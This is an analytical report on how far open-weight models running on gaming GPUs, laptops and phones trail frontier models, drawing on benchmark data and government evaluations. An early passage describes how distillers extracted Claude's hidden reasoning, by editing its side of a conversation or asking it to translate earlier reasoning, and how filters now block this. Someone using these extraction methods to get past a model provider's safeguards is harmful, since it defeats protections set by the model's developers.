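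It is much harder to tell how far the Chinese models depend on this data. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot AI collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share negligible and doubts that distillation was crucial for any of the three companies. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own answers, which another model's answers can't replace.

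The US government takes the opposite view. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that names six developers and calls distillation the "critical core" of their work. The advisory bases this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which doesn't establish how much worse the models would have been without the campaigns. It also lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but all three came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could at most have used them for later updates.

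Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. The evidence of large-scale copying is still fairly strong, since Anthropic traced accounts to particular researchers. The claim that most of the Chinese models' ability comes from this copying is not well supported.

Developers of closed models have responded to distillation mainly by hiding their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part of the output for training a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

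Anthropic has also stopped new customers from editing Claude's side of a conversation, a method distillers used to extract its hidden reasoning. Automatic filters block other attempts, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and Anthropic now charges for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The US agencies recommend also subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

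Developers can still distill frontier models indirectly. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is hard to stop them from buying other people's conversations with a model. They can also distill a large open-weight model that was trained on another model's outputs. The US agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 and read its probabilities, so it can serve as a teacher for every form of distillation. If the allegation is true, a laptop model distilled from Kimi K3 learns indirectly from Claude, and new limits on Claude accounts can't prevent that.

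## The measured lag on consumer GPUs, laptops and phones

Models that run on one gaming GPU have mostly trailed the frontier by 4 to 14 months. This lag is short, but it has varied, whereas it should stay fairly constant if small models improve mainly by learning from larger ones.

### What fits on one gaming GPU

In 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open-weight models that could run on the top gaming card of the time. Its rule requires the whole model to fit in the card's memory at about 4 bits per parameter. The card also needs about 6.6 gibibytes for the intermediate results of an 8,000-token conversation, and about 2 for other software. For the RTX 4090, whose 24 gigabytes equal 22.4 gibibytes, a model with 27 billion parameters just fits:

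13.6 (parameters) + 6.6 (intermediate results) + 2.0 (other software) = 22.2 gibibytes

Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion parameters for this card and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090.

The limit may be too high for reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimates that the intermediate results take up 15 gibibytes at that length, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. But developers can shrink the intermediate results, and users who accept slower answers can keep part of a larger model outside the card's memory.

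### Epoch AI's result

Epoch AI fitted one line to the best frontier scores over time and another to the best single-GPU scores, then measured the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

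The first three results agree closely, partly because the index at the time included the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this warning, though people's preferences also depend on style.

An average can't show whether the lag is changing. On LM Arena it was shrinking, because single-GPU models gained 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. In August 2025, GPT-5 was 79 points ahead of the best single-GPU model. If both trends continued, single-GPU models would overtake the frontier in spring 2027. That is hard to believe, and the slopes are probably too uncertain to extrapolate that far.

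### The lag for each frontier record

Epoch AI published its data, which makes it possible to calculate the lag separately for each frontier record on GPQA Diamond.

| Frontier model | Score | First single-GPU model to match it | Lag in months | Lag with the 28-billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31% | Phi-3 Medium | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 35% | Gemma 2 27B | 11.4 | 11.4 |
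| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 42% | Qwen2.5 32B | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 62% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 75% | none by August 2025 | over 8 | over 8 |

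The last column is there because the data include 32-billion-parameter models from 2024, when the RTX 4090 was still the top gaming card. Under Epoch AI's own limit, such models count only from the end of January 2025, when the RTX 5090 went on sale. With those models excluded from 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, accounts for most of that year's matches.

By either count, the lag fell by more than half between Claude 2 and o1-mini, then rose again with o1. The seven completed lags in the first count average 7.8 months, close to Epoch AI's 7.4, but only two are within a month and a half of that average.

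The lag for o1-mini was probably short because o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models and was itself fairly small, so once DeepSeek had worked out how to train such models, it could distill the ability into a 32-billion-parameter model. The full o1 was only slightly harder to match. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond seven months after o1's release. The benchmark has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions, and the two models may well have been equal.

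### The lag in 2026

Single-GPU models kept improving on the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), published in mid-April, reports 86% for Qwen3.5 27B. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* gives Alibaba's own figures of 86.0% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 84% in March 2025, so single-GPU models took at most 13 months to match it. They also took at most 13 months to match Grok 4's 87% from July 2025, since Qwen3.8 27B came out in August 2026 and scores 90.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Both lags are upper limits because another small model may have matched these scores earlier.

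GPQA Diamond scores are so high that the benchmark has little room left to separate models. The ECI has no ceiling, so it suits recent comparisons better. The table uses the 40-billion limit and the scores that Epoch AI accessed in September 2026.

| Frontier model | ECI | First small model to match it | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 126.5 | Phi-4 | 131.0 | 9.4 |
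| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | Phi-4 | 131.0 | 5.7 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 136.8 | 10.8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 144.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | 12.5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | none by September 2026 | – | over 16 |

The measured lag more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. However, Epoch AI tests mostly frontier models and leaves out many small ones, including the model distilled from R1 that matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond after four months. The ECI lag of almost 11 months for o1-mini is therefore probably too long, and the later ECI lags may be too.

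Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, came within 0.7 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 11 months. Counting that as a match shortens the lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.5 months to 11. The 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 140.9 to 146.0. The frontier first reached the lower figure 14 months before Qwen 3.5 Flash and the upper one 10 months before it. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data gave an interval of 141.0 to 151.4, and the frontier had passed the top of that range only three months before Qwen 3.5 Flash.

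Qwen 3.5 Flash is also a version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and it may differ from the one people can download. The difference is probably small, since the next generation has separate entries for the two versions and the downloadable one scored 0.9 points higher. However, someone with a gaming card would run the model at about 4 bits per parameter, which usually lowers quality a little.

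Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarized the original finding as a lag of "only a year or less". Newer data suggest that about a year is a safer estimate for early 2026, at least on broad measures of capability.

### Qwen3.8 27B

The lag may have shortened again since then. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 was eight months old at the time. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that this matched the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, released a month earlier, and was one point below that of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

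Epoch AI's table doesn't include Qwen3.8 27B, but it includes four models that scored between 51 and 53 on the index that summer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1, GLM-5.2 and the August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their ECI scores range from 152.0 to 156.2, levels the frontier first reached between November 2025 and February 2026. If Qwen3.8 27B is as capable as these four models, its lag was only six to nine months.

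Results on harder tests cast doubt on that. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62. In August, on the old version, it had been only 11 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, whose score of 63 appears in an update from Artificial Analysis (2026). The model does well on older tests and very badly on some of their successors:

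| Test | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 79.8% |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (software engineering) | 14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research on the command line) | 0.5% |

This could mean that Alibaba tuned the model to the older tests, but harder tests lower every model's score, and the leading models have also improved since August. Qwen3.8 27B should instead be compared with the frontier models of early 2026. If they also score around 20 on the new index, the estimated lag of six to nine months still holds, but if they score 35, the older tests made Qwen3.8 27B look much closer to the frontier than it was.

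The same uncertainty affects a forecast by Ahmad Osman, who runs a company that helps people use local models. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, in late 2027, and called this conservative. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of it on the old index. Osman expects local models to get closer to the frontier but stay behind it.

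Small models are much further behind on facts. On AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong guesses, Artificial Analysis found Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both medium and low effort. Qwen3.8 27B answers only 17% of the questions correctly, though it guesses on just 29% of those it can't answer.

Matching a score can also take longer, which a lag based on scores alone doesn't capture. At its highest effort setting, Qwen3.8 27B takes 28 minutes per task on the current index, compared with a median of 16 minutes for open-weight models of similar size. Those times are for Alibaba's servers.

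### The best model on a MacBook

A laptop with a lot of memory can hold larger models than a gaming card. Hugging Face tracked the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes and writes at least five tokens a second:

| Date | Model | Intelligence Index (version 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
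| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The scores come from the full-precision versions that companies host. Hugging Face estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model loses one to three points, and that the laptop version of V4 Flash loses slightly more.

The March 2025 entry looks wrong, because Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the same laptop, so the best available score couldn't have fallen. The series also omits the small reasoning models of early 2025. On the version of the index that Epoch AI used that year, QwQ-32B scored 48 and gpt-oss-20b scored 49. Since gpt-oss-20b scores about 24 on version 4.0, QwQ-32B would probably have scored well above 14. The rise from 14 to 33, which Hugging Face attributes to mixtures of experts, was therefore more gradual than it looks and partly due to reasoning.

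Hugging Face describes the rise from 10 to 47 as 4.7 times the intelligence, but a ratio of index scores doesn't measure relative intelligence, because the index averages results from many tests and its zero point depends on how hard they are. On the 2025 version, Mistral 7B scored 1 and gpt-oss-20b scored 49, which by the same reasoning would implausibly mean that small models became 49 times as intelligent in 22 months.

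The ratios also change whenever Artificial Analysis changes the tests. gpt-oss-20b scored 2.0 times as high as Gemma 3 27B on the 2025 version and about 2.4 times as high on version 4.0. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the tests' weights. Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 37 in April, but the same model now has a score of 30 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

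The ECI gives a better idea of the laptop's lag. Qwen2.5 72B matched GPT-4o after 4 months, and gpt-oss-120b matched o1-mini after 11. The July 2026 update of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 154.4, which matched Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) after 8 months. If compression to 2 bits lowers the update's score by more than 1.3 points, the newest frontier record it matches is GPT-5 Pro's, and the lag is 10 months. The laptop's lag has varied by more than a factor of two, as has the gaming card's.

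### Phones

A phone has far less memory than a laptop, and a model has to share it with other apps, so phone models usually have only a few billion parameters. Apple's 2025 on-device model had about 3 billion, and the first versions of Google's Gemini Nano had 1.8 and 3.25 billion. Neither company's phone models appear in Epoch AI's ECI table, so the best available guide to their lag is the performance of downloadable models of similar size.

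In August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. This beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54% from nearly 14 months earlier and fell just short of o1-mini's 62% from 11 months earlier. Models that run on a gaming card had matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score after about five months and o1-mini's after about four. By this measure, phones were seven to eight months behind gaming cards.

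That result probably overstates the phone model's ability. On MMLU-Pro, which tests a wider range of knowledge, Hunyuan 4B scored only 52%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini scored around 75%. The most recent frontier record it matched on that test was Claude 2.1's 50%, which was more than 20 months old. A model this small can store relatively few facts, and Tencent may also have optimized it for questions like those in GPQA Diamond.

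Newer models of this size are clearly better. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Qwen3.5 9B and 4B as the most intelligent models under 15 billion parameters that can process images. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's figures, lists the 4B model at 71% on GPQA Diamond without reasoning. The best of these phone-size results was therefore below the 75% that o1 had scored 15 months earlier.

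E4B, the version of Google's Gemma 4 for small devices, takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Local AI Rig's *LLM Leaderboard 2026* (2026) gives it 19 on the Intelligence Index, about half the score of Gemma 4 31B. That is still higher than the score of the best model the top MacBook could run in October 2024, 18 months before Gemma 4 came out.

Osman says models as good as GPT-4o now run on an iPhone, but doesn't name a model or a test. This is very likely false for factual knowledge but plausible for science questions. In 2025, Hunyuan 4B beat GPT-4o's score of 49% on GPQA Diamond.

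### Which questions a local model can answer

Many people don't need a frontier model for everyday questions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on over a million questions, about half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. They counted a model as local if it had up to 20 billion active parameters, which includes gpt-oss-120b, the largest they tested, though it needs a high-end laptop.

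For 88.7% of the questions, at least one local model gave a correct answer. A user would reach this headline figure only by always knowing which model to ask. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% correctly, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, answered 49.6%.

Choosing the best of so many answers raises the score a lot, especially on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If 20 models guessed at random among ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The local models did much better than guess, but some of their combined success is luck. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge a selection effect, which helps explain why their local models together beat a group of three frontier models on several tests. The 71.3% figure is a better estimate of what someone with one good local model can expect.

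Results also depended on the kind of question. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the general reasoning problems. The combined models correctly answered over 93% of creative and humanities questions but only about 60% of those in architecture and engineering.

For chat prompts, the study counted a local model's answer as a success if another AI model judged it at least as good as a reference answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model that was well behind GPT-5. Many chat prompts are also so easy that a better model can't give a noticeably better answer. The study therefore measures how often a local model is good enough, which can improve even while its lag behind frontier models stays the same.

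That share has grown quickly. The best local model succeeded on 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The trend probably overstates the improvement, because the models aren't equivalent. The 2023 entry, Mixtral 8x7B, appears to be the version without instruction tuning, which would put it at a disadvantage in chat. The 2024 entry, Llama 3.1 8B, scores slightly lower than Mixtral on the ECI and is about a fifteenth the size of gpt-oss-120b. Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning problems than on easier ones.

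Someone who uses a local model for easy questions and a frontier model for hard ones can get much of the benefit of both. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a program that sent 80% of questions to the right model cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending every question to Qwen3-235B in a data center. The savings come from using smaller models, not from the laptop chips, which are less efficient than data-center chips. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max.

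### Memory sizes and prices

Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that the memory available to local AI chips grew about 126-fold from 2012 to 2025, or 45% a year. Much of this growth came from computers such as Apple's, in which the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory.

Memory capacity has recently grown much more slowly on the devices discussed here. The top gaming card had 24 gigabytes in 2020 and has 32 today. The top MacBook Pro still has a maximum of 128 gigabytes, though its memory bandwidth rose by about half over three generations of chips, from 400 to 614 gigabytes a second.

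Older cards with plenty of memory have kept their value. Osman said in 2026 that RTX 3090 cards, which came out in 2020, were selling for more than their original price. This is one person's observation, but it would make sense if demand for local AI had grown faster than the supply of cards that can run it.

The most recent increase in gaming-card memory shortened the lag by a month or two. Under the previous limit of 28 billion parameters, the first model to match o1-mini on GPQA Diamond would have been EXAONE Deep 7.8B in March 2025, after 6.2 months. The RTX 5090 can run DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which matched o1-mini after 4.6 months. Industry reports suggest that the card's successor won't arrive before 2028. If so, single-GPU models will have to keep up with the frontier for at least another year without more memory.

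## The lag of open-weight models on private and government tests

People can run a model at home only if they have its parameters, so nearly all on-device models are open-weight. The models that Apple and Google build into phones are exceptions. A downloadable laptop model can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size, so it lags the frontier by at least as much. In practice it lags by more, because the leading open-weight models don't fit on consumer hardware. Most of them have over a trillion parameters.

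Government institutes have also tested these large models on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. The results help show how much public benchmarks overstate the abilities of models that developers have tuned to them, a particular concern with small models.

### Epoch AI's three estimates

Epoch AI has measured the lag of open-weight models three times, with a different method each time. In 2024 it found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. TIME reported that the researchers compared top models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and looked at how much compute went into training them.

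In October 2025, Epoch AI switched to the ECI. It drew one line through the best scores over time and another through the best open-weight scores, then measured the time between them at each score. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline figure was 3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini came out.

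The third estimate covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last day on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11).

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. An open-weight model can therefore count as matching a model that is probably better. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag rose to six months.

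In early 2026, the best models that could run on a single gaming card were about a year behind the frontier on the ECI. If the best open-weight models of any size were six months behind, having to fit on one card added roughly another six months.

### Converting months into points

A lag of four months doesn't fit a gap of 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, four months should correspond to about 5 points:

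14 points a year × 4/12 of a year = 4.7 points

The lenient matching rule explains most of the difference. The lag is calculated with this rule, which treats scores as equal if their difference could be noise, while the gap is the difference in raw scores. With the stricter rule, six months corresponds to 7 points, close to the measured 8.

The frontier also moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, it rose 6 points in the three months from o1-mini to o1, and then only 2 points in the next three and a half. Suppose the frontier stays at 150 for six months, jumps to 157 and stays there for another six. That is an average pace of 14 points a year. If the best open-weight model scores 150 throughout the second half of the year, the gap is always 7 points. The lag depends on when the clock starts:

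| Clock starts | Lag over the six months | Average | Points at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the frontier leaves 150 | 0 to 6 months | 3 months | 3.5 |
| When the frontier first reaches 150 | 6 to 12 months | 9 months | 10.5 |

Epoch AI's 2026 method measures lags from when the frontier moves ahead. This gives shorter lags than the method used for gaming cards and laptops, which measures from when the frontier first reaches a score.

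The lag also depends on the date it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it on the day each model's weights became public, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Most of the other major releases had longer lags at launch: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

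Measuring the lag only when a record-setting open-weight model is released understates the average lag, because the lag grows until the next record. If a new open-weight record comes every three months, the average lag over all days is about a month and a half longer than the lag at release.

The gap also changes with each release. In Epoch AI's scores for early 2026, the gap narrowed to 6.0 points when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in late January, and widened to 9.5 points in March when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

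### Public and private benchmarks

Epoch AI warns that its 2026 estimate of the lag may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which are harder to tune a model to.

A study posted on an online forum in 2026 compared how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models on private and public benchmarks. For each of 17 benchmarks, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. They then measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so, which gave about 110 lags. Recent open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

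Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference of about four months. The two sets of benchmarks test different abilities, and all three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private. Some private questions may also have leaked to closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to their developers' servers. Either could raise the closed models' scores and make the lag look longer.

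The method also counts a separate lag for each threshold when an open-weight model crosses several at once, so one release can appear as both five and nine months behind. Epoch AI's method would count only the lag for the most recent level the model had matched.

If private tests also added four months to the lag of small models, those that run on a gaming card would lag by about 16 months instead of about a year. This is a rough guess, because the study followed the best open-weight models, most of which are much larger.

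### The US government's evaluations

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results showed the model to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were private or nearly so. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school testing, where a student's ability and the difficulty of each question are estimated together:

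chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI then rescaled capability so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three-quarters of the time.

This method gives each model a single capability score, although V4 Pro's results varied widely between areas. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests but scored lower in the other areas, with 32% against 46% on hacking challenges, 44% against 60% on a private programming test and 46% against 63% on abstract reasoning. CAISI gave the five areas equal weight, and a different weighting would give a different lag. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks.

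However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish, so its two-month figure is less reliable.

CAISI put the American lead over China at roughly 8 months and did not report that it was growing. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The lag may be shorter partly because this evaluation left out the abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4 Pro had done badly.

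Both evaluations test programming with the public SWE-Bench Verified and with PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In PortBench, models must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
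| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has almost the same two scores as GLM-5.2, so the wider private gap is weaker evidence of tuning than it seems. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to the public test, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Z.ai places GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which the PortBench result makes hard to believe.

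### Cyber tests

Government institutes have tested hacking ability most closely, because an open-weight release makes it permanently available to everyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports two kinds of test.

The first consists of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

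In the second test, models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Still, the results suggest the lag is longer for tasks that require planning and acting over many steps.

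These lags are measured against closed models from before a large jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains UK AISI had ever recorded, and the institute cautioned that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will make similar gains.

Kimi K3 had not done so by July. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities.

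Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer, but estimates of its lag range from nothing to seven months. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, which may be described in their training data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. That puts it at the level of early 2026, before the jump in April.

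The October estimate of 6 to 7 months and UK AISI's earlier measurement of 4 to 5 months come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown. A similar lag appears outside cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture from photos, on which open-weight models were about 7 months behind.

### Different lags for the same model

Two models have been run on enough of these tests to show how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives their lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

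| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | up to 2 months (coding only) |
| Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | at least 7 months | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | – | 4 months |
| CAISI, all areas | 8 months | 6 months |

The lag for V4 Pro varies fourfold across the rows. The developers report the shortest lags, and the longest come from tests that are private or require long sequences of actions. V4 Pro may be almost as good as a frontier model for help with mathematics problems, but when working through a long task alone, it is likely to perform like a frontier model from the previous year.

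### Models that companies hold back

A developer has a closed model's capability before releasing it, so the lag measured from release dates can understate how far behind open-weight developers are. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the measured lag is six months, but the open-weight developer is nine months behind. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

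Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend important software, so that they could find weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker. Even if they are right, the lag was longer than five months, because Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it.

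Open-weight developers also delay or restrict access to their models, which partly offsets this. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it first offered the model on its own servers.

Only the public release dates matter to someone who wants to run a model at home, but delays before release can distort the trend in the lag. If frontier companies start to hold their models back for longer, the measured lag shrinks even though open-weight developers haven't become any faster.

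### Errors in running open-weight models

Closed models run on their developers' servers, but testers can run an open-weight model anywhere. Owners of a private benchmark may not want to send its questions to the model's developer, who could keep them, so they often use another hosting company that promises not to store data. That company may set up the model slightly wrong, which lowers its scores without any obvious sign of failure. Such errors make the lag look longer than it is, especially on private benchmarks, and may explain part of the difference in lag between private and public benchmarks.

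CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It also checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Hosting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the 8-month lag, though matching a published score on short science questions doesn't rule out problems in long tasks.

Small choices in how a model is tested can also affect its scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

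### Whether the lag is changing

On the Intelligence Index, open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* examines the 23 open-weight models that set a new record among the 324 it tracks. Their lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. UK AISI's cyber tests also show a shorter lag than in 2025.

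The forum study found the opposite, with the lag shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing since then on both public and private benchmarks. Earlier results from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, are consistent with this. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that R1 never matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks, and that no other open-weight model had done so after 11 months.

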